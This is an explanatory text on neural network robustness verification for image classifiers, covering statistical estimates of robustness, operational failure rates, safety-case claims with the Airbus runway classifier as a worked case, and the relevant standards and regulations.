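- **The budget and the restarts.** These include the number of steps, the step size, the number of random starts and, for searches without gradients, the number of times they ran the network. A large number of steps is not enough, because Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step often stops improving after a few. The report should show whether doubling the budget still lowers the result.
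- **Adaptation to the network.** The testers should describe any part of the system that could mislead a standard search, such as random behaviour, extra outputs or a filter in front of the network, and explain how they changed the search to deal with it. If they made no changes, the report should state that too.
- **A check that the search works.** At an l∞ radius of 0.5, all perturbation sets share the same grey picture, so with ten equally common classes true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If a search still reports 60% at that radius, the search is failing, and its results at smaller radii are not evidence of robustness either.

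## From verified inputs to a failure rate in operation

A proof of local robustness covers altered versions of a picture already collected, but a safety argument concerns pictures the system has yet to receive, and these two groups barely overlap. At an l∞ radius of 0.1, for example, no MNIST test picture lies in another's perturbation set, and a new digit will almost certainly lie outside all of them too. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that network designers would ideally like to know about every relevant perturbation set, not just one. Unless the system checks each picture as it arrives, as Leino and colleagues' classifier does, any claim about new pictures has to be inferred statistically from the verified ones.

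### Treating the test set as a sample

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the number of inputs proved robust divided by the number of inputs. If the n test pictures are a random sample of what the system will meet, this share p is also an estimate for new pictures. A 95% confidence interval extends about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

to either side of it.

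The MNIST network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an empirical robust accuracy of 93.96% on 10,000 pictures. After allowing for sampling error, its true robust accuracy on new digits of the same kind lies between 92.8% and 94.4%, with 95% confidence. With only 100 pictures, a measured accuracy of 93% would have an interval from about 88% to 98%.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent draws from the same source as the operational inputs. A test set with equal numbers of every class usually breaks this assumption, and so do a thousand frames from three videos. The developers also must not have used the pictures to choose the network or its settings, though Kaulen and colleagues found this use to be common. Filtering the pictures by difficulty, as the designers of several competition benchmarks did, also makes the calculation invalid.

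*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) objects to judging robustness by sampling at all, and cites the verification competition as an example. Points where a classifier is not locally robust must exist, so a sample that contains none of them has missed them. This is a good objection to claiming that a network is robust everywhere, but a claim that it is robust at some share of inputs already allows for such points. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) use this weaker claim as a definition in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, calling a network probabilistically robust if it is locally robust at a random input with at least a stated probability.

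A picture counts against the network if any altered version of it gets the wrong label, even if no camera ever produces that version. A robust share of 93% therefore does not mean a failure rate of 7% in operation.

### A radius for each picture

The robust share also depends on the chosen radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead look for each picture's critical ε, the largest radius at which the network provably keeps the correct label. The values for many pictures form a robustness distribution, which gives the robust share at any radius.

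In practice they find a lower bound on each critical ε. A search similar to repeated halving runs a complete verifier on a grid of radii from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, to find the largest radius at which it can prove that the classification stays the same. For the two-neuron network at (0, 0), where the exact limit is 1.25, extending this grid would give 1.249. If the verifier times out near the limit, the recorded value can be much too low.

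Bosman and colleagues did this for 12 MNIST classifiers, using 100 training and 100 test pictures and leaving out those a network misclassified. The best network at one radius was not always the best at another. One network was robust for 100% of the training pictures at a radius of 0.012 but only 49% at 0.04, while another was robust for 93% and 66% at the same radii.

They found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test pictures, and they take this as a sign that the distributions carry over to new inputs. A small difference may still exist. The average critical ε was higher on the training pictures for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two, but this could be chance because all the networks share the same pictures.

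A formula for the whole distribution would let us predict how often very small radii occur among unseen pictures. With 100 pictures, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, for 11 of the 12 networks. With 400 pictures, the test no longer supported it. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values on a grid. But a larger sample also makes a wrong formula easier to detect, and a safety argument would rely on the formula for the smallest radii, where 100 pictures provide the least evidence.

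Finding one critical ε took nearly two hours on average, even for these small networks. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier reached no answer at any radius for 62% of the test images. Bosman and colleagues therefore draw no general conclusions from their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign results.

### How likely a random change is to cause an error

Two networks can both violate local robustness even though one has far more counterexamples than the other. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) therefore measure the probability that a network mislabels a randomly altered version of a picture. One minus this probability is called probabilistic robustness. Its value depends on how the altered versions are drawn, usually with every image in the perturbation set equally likely.

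The two-neuron network has counterexamples around (0, 0) at every radius above 1.25. They fill 0.4% of the square at a radius of 1.26 and 2.0% at 1.3. A verifier returns "violated" in both cases, but the probability that a random change causes an error is five times as high at 1.3.

For images the probability can be so small that ordinary sampling never finds an error. Webb and colleagues use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the rare event in stages:

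1. Draw 10,000 random altered versions and calculate each one's margin.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a threshold.
3. Copy these survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

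If nine stages each keep 10% of their samples and a tenth stage keeps 30%, the estimate is 0.1⁹ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. When no counterexample exists, the stages would never end, so the method stops and reports zero once the estimate falls below a preset limit.

One test of splitting used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172 in about three seconds each. Ordinary sampling took about three minutes per property and found no counterexample for eight of them, even with ten billion samples. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, taking five to fifteen minutes per estimate.

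A counterexample found this way is as conclusive as any other. A result of zero is weaker than a proof, since it means only that the probability is likely below the limit. Even if the probability were exactly zero, isolated counterexamples could exist, because a single point has no volume. Randomised smoothing also estimates probabilities by sampling, but it uses them to certify a voting classifier rather than the original network.

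*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness, meaning robustness to most changes, as a middle ground between average accuracy and worst-case robustness. Adversarial training, which targets the worst case, also seems to work well for this weaker aim. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. In most cases adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for it, although those methods kept accuracy on unaltered pictures higher. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports that giving the most extreme counterexamples less weight during adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness further.

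Each of these probabilities applies to a single picture. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) covers new pictures by drawing them from a generator, a program that produces artificial inputs. It runs multi-level splitting on some of these pictures, then fits a linear model that predicts the error probability of the rest from their margins under random changes. Despite the title, the result is an estimate, not a guarantee, and it applies to real inputs only to the extent that the generated pictures resemble them.

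Conformal prediction returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain a new input's true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, without a model of how inputs arise. The developer takes 999 labelled pictures not used in training and scores how badly the true label fits each one, for example as 1 minus the network's probability for that label. The 950th smallest score becomes the threshold, and for a new picture the system returns every label that scores no higher. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among all 1,000 scores, so it falls within the threshold at least 95% of the time.

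Robustness bounds can extend this guarantee to altered pictures. If a Lipschitz bound shows that no change within ε raises a score by more than δ, adding δ to the threshold preserves the guarantee. The 95% is still an average over all pictures, so the rate can be much lower for a rare kind of picture. The system also needs a way to handle sets with several labels.

### Weighting errors by how often they will matter

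A failure rate in operation has to reflect how often each kind of input occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. They divide the input space into small regions called cells and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

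Here Opᵢ is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The rates measure errors against the true label, so a stable but wrong prediction counts as an error.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier operates in three kinds of conditions. Real cells are far smaller than these, so each row represents a large group of cells.

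| Conditions | Share of operation | Misclassification rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Rain | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00132 |

The classifier makes about one error in 760 inputs, a rate of about 0.0013, and about three quarters of the errors occur in low sun, the rarest condition. Eliminating every daylight error would lower the overall rate only to 0.00125, whereas halving the error rate in low sun would lower it to 0.00082. The unweighted average of the rates for the three conditions is 0.007, about five times the overall rate.

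For real data, the method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same label. Dong and colleagues rely here on Yang and colleagues' measurements of how far apart the classes are.
2. Fit a smooth probability curve to operational data and read off each cell's share.
3. Estimate each cell's misclassification rate by sampling. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from them. An empty cell takes the label that the network itself gives most often there, and a cell with conflicting labels counts as entirely wrong.
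4. Add up the weighted rates, and use the uncertainty in the estimates to calculate an upper confidence limit.

A proof that covers a whole cell sets that cell's failure rate to zero. Dong and colleagues suggest reducing the rate partially when a proof covers only part of a cell, but for images the reduction is negligible. If the proved radius is 90% of the cell's radius, the proof covers 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the cell's volume for a 784-pixel digit, or about 10⁻³⁶. The reduction would be larger if real inputs were known to cluster near the centre of the cell, but the method assumes that they are spread evenly.

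### What the case studies found

The first test was a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, in which points in a square stand for inputs such as traffic lights. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.49%. The unweighted average across the cells was 0.30%, because errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs also fell.

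The network's error on ordinary test points was 1.80%, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the failure rate, so the two figures should roughly agree. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the difference. It labels an empty cell by the network's own vote, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts no errors there.

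The reported upper limit, 0.4899%, also looks too low. It matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as the variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

The space of possible images has far too many cells to list, so the researchers used a second network to compress each image to a few numbers and estimated the operational profile from those. They then sampled perturbation sets around collected images, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

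| Network | Error on test pictures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training almost doubled the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but cut the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. That reduction depends on the assumption about inputs within a cell. A radius of 0.1 adds random noise of up to 25 grey levels to every colour value, and a good camera may never produce such pictures. The ordinary network might then be the better choice. The MNIST estimates are much lower than the unweighted averages for the same networks, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that the weights are very uneven. The profiles came from the datasets themselves, so none of the four figures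 describes a real use.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, where adversarial training again lowered the estimated failure rate. On a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, the same training reduced the detector's average precision on test pictures from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs it fell to 0.52. They warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable. For a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, their estimate agreed with ordinary sampling.

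Dong and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, so the data may not represent the operational profile. The label of an empty cell is a guess, and the network may be worse than random in some regions. The calculation treats the estimates for different cells as independent, an assumption they admit is hard to justify. For images, it counts only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of perturbation sets and ignores the uncertainty in the profile and in each local rate.

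### How many tests a failure rate requires

A developer can avoid cells altogether by testing the system on random operational inputs and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires n = 2,995, or about 3,000 tests without a single failure. The number grows in proportion to the claim, so a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million tests. If one failure occurs, the claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 tests in total, provided that the developer planned for this possibility in advance.

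The network is also likely to pass only if its true failure rate is well below the claimed limit. A network that fails on 1 in 2,000 inputs satisfies the claim but has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 1 in 28,000.

Each test needs a correct label and must be independent of the others. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames are 100 seconds of video, and they may all show the same street. Ten thousand noisy versions of one picture provide evidence about inputs close to that picture but hardly any about other pictures. Retraining produces a different network, so the count of tests starts again from zero.

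Random testing also includes few tests in rare conditions. In the traffic-sign example, only about 150 of 3,000 tests would take place in low sun, although most of the errors occur there. Dong and colleagues' formula lets a developer test those conditions more heavily and correct for this with the weights, but the total is then only as reliable as the weights.

### Adversaries and changing conditions

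All these estimates assume that inputs arise by chance. An adversary can choose the conditions. In the traffic-sign example, waiting for low sun raises the failure rate from 0.00132 to 0.02. An adversary who can also alter the picture needs only one counterexample, however rare. For the two-neuron network at a radius of 1.2501, about one in 25,000 random points in the square is a counterexample, but anyone who knows the weights can write one down immediately.

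The gap is wider for images. Dong and colleagues estimated that the ordinary MNIST network in the table above makes fewer than one error in 2,000 under random changes of up to 0.3. Yet the DeepFool attack fooled the same network with an average change of only 0.2. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss counterexamples of this kind, and that the distance to the nearest one may matter more when the system faces an effective adversary. A worst-case proof still holds against such an adversary, for the pictures and the radius it covers. The robust share also remains meaningful if the adversary can alter pictures but can't choose which ones the system receives.

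A change in the operational profile can make the estimate wrong even without an adversary. Suppose the traffic-sign system moves to a region where low sun accounts for 25% of its inputs and clear daylight for 50%. Its failure rate rises from 0.00132 to 0.0053, about four times as high, although the network and all its local rates are unchanged. If the new proportions are unknown, the only safe figure is the highest rate for any single condition in the table, 0.02. That figure does not cover snow, which the table does not include.

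Dong and colleagues propose estimating the profile continuously during operation and using a program to detect sudden changes. Neither step needs labels, so a system can update the weights by itself. The misclassification rates are harder to update, because measuring them on a new kind of input requires correct labels.

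## How a safety case should state the property

A developer with robustness proofs for some test pictures, counterexamples for others and an estimated failure rate still needs a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It needs careful wording, because the developer can easily overstate a proof about a few thousand photographs as "the classifier is robust" a few pages later.

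### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates are built from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

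A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to confirm or refute directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims. Each step needs its own justification, called a side claim in the templates. For example, a developer might replace "the classifier copes with changing light" with "the label stays the same when every pixel brightens by up to 20 grey levels". A verifier can prove this narrower claim, but it can't prove the side claim that changing light affects the picture in this way.

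The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Some defeaters suggest the claim is false, such as a counterexample within the radius. Others only weaken the support for it. For example, researchers found that a library shared by two verifiers miscalculated average pooling. The affected proofs were no longer a good reason to believe the networks were robust, but the error did not show that the networks were less robust.

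### The objection to pointwise robustness

Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, which is part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, doubt that local robustness supports any useful safety claim. They call it pointwise robustness and give three reasons for their doubt:

1. It is difficult to define meaningful regions around an input and meaningful ways of altering it.
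2. The regions in current use are "arbitrary and conservative".
3. Nobody can list all the inputs near which the label should stay the same, because nobody can predict every future input.

Some researchers conclude that it is unclear which claim a pointwise analysis could support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) go further in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), stating that pointwise robustness provides no evidence that a system is robust. They want researchers to write new specifications that contribute directly to a safety case. They also warn that some vision algorithms may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

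Khlaaf and Ryan are more optimistic about systems that engineers can specify exactly. The collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex checked are an example, because a table already gave the right advisory for every situation, whereas no such table exists for photographs of pedestrians.

The first two reasons are weaker now than when Khlaaf and Ryan wrote. A verifier can now check brightness, blur or camera movement directly, and experiments with people can suggest how large a change to allow. But many studies still choose the region by convention. For instance, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) says it uses the l∞ distance because other verification research does. Following convention makes results easier to compare, but a safety assessor would need a reason for the choice that is connected to the system's use.

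The third reason still holds unless the system checks every picture as it arrives or the developer can justify treating the collected pictures as a random sample.

### Narrower claims that a proof can support

The objection works well against a broad claim such as "the vision system is robust", but a proof can still support a narrower one. The 2021 templates by Khlaaf, Ryan and others give robustness evidence a limited role. They list insufficient stability as a doubt the developer must answer, and suggest either testing with small input changes or combining several networks.

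A proof shows more firmly than a test does that a network classifies near-identical pictures alike, but only for the pictures and changes it covers. Combining networks may help less than expected, because networks that classify the same altered picture may not fail independently. Szegedy and colleagues found that many counterexamples fool several networks at once. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five sensors, each with a precision and recall of 0.9, would reach 0.991 by majority vote, but this assumes that the sensors are independent.

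A robustness proof can also make up for a weakness of safety monitors. A monitor is a simpler program that checks whether the system is within safe limits and intervenes if it is not. The templates recommend monitors because it is hard to show that a neural network is reliable enough by itself. However, they note that a monitor may miss an unstable output if every value is within the permitted limits. If a small change to a picture turns "person" into "vehicle", a monitor that accepts both labels will not intervene. The proof rules out such changes of label near the pictures it covers.

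The templates also describe a two-step reliability argument. The developer first gathers evidence from development, which may include formal verification of robustness, and then uses failure-free operation to increase confidence. In this argument, the robustness proof contributes to a reliability estimate, as it can in Dong and colleagues' model, but does not replace it.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a widely used process from the University of York for building such arguments. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes how AMLAS patterns structure the safety case for a parking system's object detector, with separate arguments about the data, the network's design and training, and its testing. Under AMLAS, developers derive performance and robustness requirements from the system's hazards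 before they verify the network. This partly answers the complaint about arbitrary regions, because the hazard determines which changes matter.

For a system that warns pilots about people on a taxiway, the claims might run as follows:

1. The system warns the crew in time, and reliably enough for the stated operation.
2. In daylight, the classifier labels pictures of people correctly at the required rate.
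3. Uniform changes in brightness, up to a stated limit, do not make it mislabel those pictures.

Robustness proofs support the third claim for the pictures the verifier checked. The second claim also needs evidence about accuracy on unaltered pictures, about how well the test pictures represent real ones, and about conditions such as rain and glare. The first claim also depends on the camera, the program that locates objects, and the crew's response.

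### The Airbus runway object classifier

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* shows what a verifier can contribute to a safety case. Researchers from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus studied a prototype network that labels an object as an aircraft, a vehicle or a person, or returns "negative" when there is no object. The pictures came from taxiing videos recorded during a project that equipped 400 flights to collect data. Each was a 224×224-pixel greyscale crop centred on an object, and the researchers shrank it to 32×32 pixels for the network.

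The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures, or 85.3%. Airbus does not plan to use this version in its products. The researchers used Marabou to check the correctly classified pictures against independent noise in each pixel and against the brightness and contrast changes described earlier. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. A contrast change of up to 10% multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed grey level of 0.2585 by a number between 0.9 and 1.1.

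They allowed up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per picture. For noise and brightness, they reported results for 1,097 pictures and left out the 48 whose analysis timed out. The contrast results cover all 1,145. The last column gives the proofs as a share of all 1,342 test pictures.

| Change | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Proved, share of all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 80.0% |
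| Brightness, up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 71.4% |
| Contrast, up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Contrast, up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Noise, up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 17.5% |
| Noise, up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1.0% |

The researchers conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Some of the gap between noise and brightness is unavoidable, because noise of up to 0.1 includes every uniform brightness change of up to 0.1. But the gap is large, with 14 proofs for noise and 1,073 for brightness.

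About half the pictures remained undecided for noise of up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Much smaller networks can avoid this problem. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes two networks for a space application, each with one layer of ten neurons, for which Marabou always gives a definite answer.

The Airbus study saved time by deducing about 60% of its answers from earlier ones. A proof for contrast changes of up to 50% also covers changes of up to 20%, 30% or 40%, and a counterexample at a small range is also a counterexample at any larger range. This reasoning is valid, but any error in the original verdict carries over. If Marabou wrongly reported a proof at 50%, the same mistake would appear in the results for the smaller ranges.

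The strongest claim that the brightness results support is:

> For 958 of the 1,342 test pictures (71.4%), Marabou proved that this network gives the correct label to every version of the 32×32 picture made by adding the same number, between −0.5 and 0.5, to all its pixels.

The percentage depends heavily on which pictures are counted in the total. The same 958 proofs cover 87.3% of the 1,097 pictures in the brightness analysis. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only the higher one would not know that it excludes the misclassified pictures and the 48 that timed out.

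The claim also covers less than "robust to changes in brightness" suggests. The paper's formula has no upper limit on pixel values, so a pixel at 0.8 can rise to 1.3. A camera cannot record values above 1, which is white, so bright areas lose their detail. A proof about the formula therefore does not necessarily cover an overexposed photograph.

The noise results apply to the reduced image that enters the network. If the reduction averages blocks of 7×7 pixels, it makes camera noise that is independent between pixels about seven times smaller. The test may then use stronger noise than the camera noise that reaches the network. A claim about the camera would have to include the reduction step.

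Finally, the study treats every wrong label as equally bad. Confusing an aircraft with a vehicle may matter less than labelling a person "negative". A verifier could instead check that no picture of a person gets the label "negative", which is an allowed-set condition. The totals in the table combine all four classes, so they do not show how often this property holds.

### What a claim has to state

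*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim of an assurance case identify the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. Leaving out one of these can make a claim hard to use. One example claim in the 2021 templates is that a system correctly identifies 95% of traffic lights in Vitoria, with 60% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the underlying study did not describe the environmental conditions in depth, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim applies at night or in rain.

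A claim about robustness should state the following:

- **The network and its arithmetic.** The claim should identify the exact weights, any processing before the network, the number format, and the hardware and software that will run it. Results can vary greatly with the random seed alone, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* warns. The arithmetic matters because Murray found counterexamples to certificates that were valid only in exact arithmetic.
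- **The inputs.** The developer should state how many pictures the verifier checked, where they came from, and which ones the results leave out. It should also be clear whether anyone used the same pictures to choose the network's settings.
- **The perturbation set and the reason for choosing it.** The claim needs the distance and radius, or the transformation and its range, as well as a link to the conditions of use. The radius should be the one in the proof. Murray, for example, trained some networks for a radius of 0.4 but certified them at 0.3.
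- **Stable or correct output.** "The label does not change" and "the label stays correct" are different claims. If several labels are acceptable, the claim should list them.
- **Proof, probability or test.** "Proved", "holds with 99.9% confidence" and "AutoAttack found no counterexample" describe different kinds of evidence. The word "verified" can refer to any of them and is best avoided without an explanation.
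- **The tool and the grounds for trusting it.** The developer should give the verifier's version and settings, any known unsound verdicts, and any independent check of the result.
- **Undecided cases.** The claim should give their number and the time limit, and should not count them as proved.
- **Exclusions.** These include other kinds of change, parts of the system that the proof does not cover, and events that would require a new analysis, such as fitting a different camera.

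Justifying a radius often requires a calculation. Suppose sensor noise is Gaussian and independent for each value, with a standard deviation of one grey level, and the camera rounds each value to the nearest level. A radius of two levels is then too small. About 1.2% of values will move by more than two levels, which is about 38 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so almost every noisy picture lies outside the perturbation set. A radius of five levels would include all but about one picture in 8,600.

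Several well-stated claims may not combine into a stronger one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the results share causes of failure and how their coverage differs. For example, a proof about small pixel changes to daylight images cannot make up for a lack of tests in rain.

### Rewriting "the classifier is robust"

A short claim can omit a lot, as it would for the CIFAR-10 network CNN-7, trained with MTL-IBP for a radius of 2/255. Based on figures from Ladner and colleagues, the network's 10,000 test pictures fall into four groups.

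| Result | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and proved robust | 6,604 | 66.04% |
| Correct, but undecided after 1,000 seconds | 658 | 6.58% |
| Correct, but with a counterexample | 1,092 | 10.92% |
| Misclassified without any alteration | 1,646 | 16.46% |

The count of 1,092 correctly classified pictures with a counterexample comes from subtraction, which assumes that all 658 timeouts involved correctly classified pictures. This is likely, because a misclassified picture violates the property before it is altered and needs no further search. If some timeouts did involve misclassified pictures, the count would be higher.

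"The classifier is robust" is false for at least the 1,092 pictures with a counterexample. "The classifier is 66% robust" is better, but it omits the radius and could mean that 66% of altered images keep their label. An accurate version would be:

> This CNN-7 network correctly classifies 8,354 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For 6,604 of them (66.04% of the test set), α,β-CROWN proved that the network, assuming exact real arithmetic, gives the correct label to every valid image in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2/255. It did not finish with a proof or a counterexample for 658 images within 1,000 seconds each. For the other 1,092, the network misclassifies at least one valid image within the 2/255 limit. The claim does not cover other images, larger changes, or rounding errors in the software that runs the network.

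In a safety case, the developer would also identify the weights file, state the version and settings of α,β-CROWN, and give reasons for trusting its proofs. The radius also needs a better justification, because the fact that researchers commonly use 2/255 for this dataset does not connect it to a camera or a hazard.

A safety case should state any claim about new pictures separately, because it needs further assumptions. If the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures the network will see in use, the share of new pictures that it classifies correctly and robustly is between about 65.1% and 73.5%, with 95% confidence. The range allows for sampling error and for the undecided pictures, which may or may not be robust.

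That estimate is also valid only if nobody used the test pictures to choose the network's settings. Kaulen and colleagues found that this common practice inflates results. A developer would have to rule it out for CNN-7 before using the estimate.

### What standards and regulators ask

Standards and regulations give developers reasons to produce robustness evidence, but they generally let the developer choose the radius and the share of inputs that must be proved robust. Some of the main documents were still changing at the end of 2025, so the table gives the date of each status, and developers should check for later editions.

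| Document | Status | Approach to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard, published in 2023 | Method for using formal methods to assess neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification for road vehicles, published in December 2024 | Safety requirements for AI, supported by an assurance argument |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024; EASA proposed formal provisions in November 2025 | Stability throughout the operating domain, and robustness in adverse conditions |
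| ForMuLA | Technical report, published in April 2023 | Study of how formal methods could support aviation approval |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | In preparation at the end of 2025 | Development process for aviation products that use machine learning |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since August 2024, with later starting dates for its requirements | An "appropriate level" of robustness for high-risk systems |

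ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard closest to neural network verification, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It covers properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same or nearly the same over a stated region of inputs. Following the standard can help a developer describe a proof clearly, but it does not establish that the region is relevant to safety.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is a step below a full international standard. Under it, developers start from the safety of the vehicle, derive requirements for the AI system, gather evidence and explain in an assurance argument why the remaining risk is acceptable. A robustness proof can be part of that evidence. This approach fits the reply to Khlaaf and Ryan, because developers have to identify the safety requirement before deciding what the proof should cover.

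The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a more demanding aim for stability in its concept paper, asking for evidence that covers the whole operating domain, not just chosen pictures. Local proofs alone cannot provide this evidence for photographs. According to the Airbus study, EASA expects formal verification to become an accepted way of showing compliance but considers current methods limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express.

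EASA and Collins Aerospace explored this use in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Their example was a network that estimates how long a mechanical part will remain usable. Engineers can state some of the network's required behaviour exactly, for instance that the estimate should not rise when the signs of wear get worse. This avoids part of the difficulty with photographs, where nobody can write an exact rule for what counts as a person. ForMuLA is a technical study, so its methods are not mandatory.

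SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing ARP6983/ED-324. The document is meant to describe an acceptable process for developing products that contain machine learning, from requirements and data to verification. A developer who used a draft should name its version, because the final requirements may differ.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but does not require a mathematical proof or specify a radius. A developer could use the CNN-7 results as evidence, but would still have to argue that proofs for 66.04% of the test pictures are enough for the intended use.

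Harmonised standards are meant to make this requirement more specific. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a developer who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not completed the set for the AI Act by the end of 2025. ISO/IEC 24029-2's status as an international standard is not enough to create that presumption.

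The Act originally set starting dates of August 2026 for many high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late. Which dates apply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

Article 15 does not apply directly to every system discussed here. Under the Act, most requirements for aircraft and road vehicles come from the existing laws for those products, which the EU must update with the Act's requirements in mind. The developers of a runway classifier would therefore mainly follow EASA's rules, even though both documents cover robustness.
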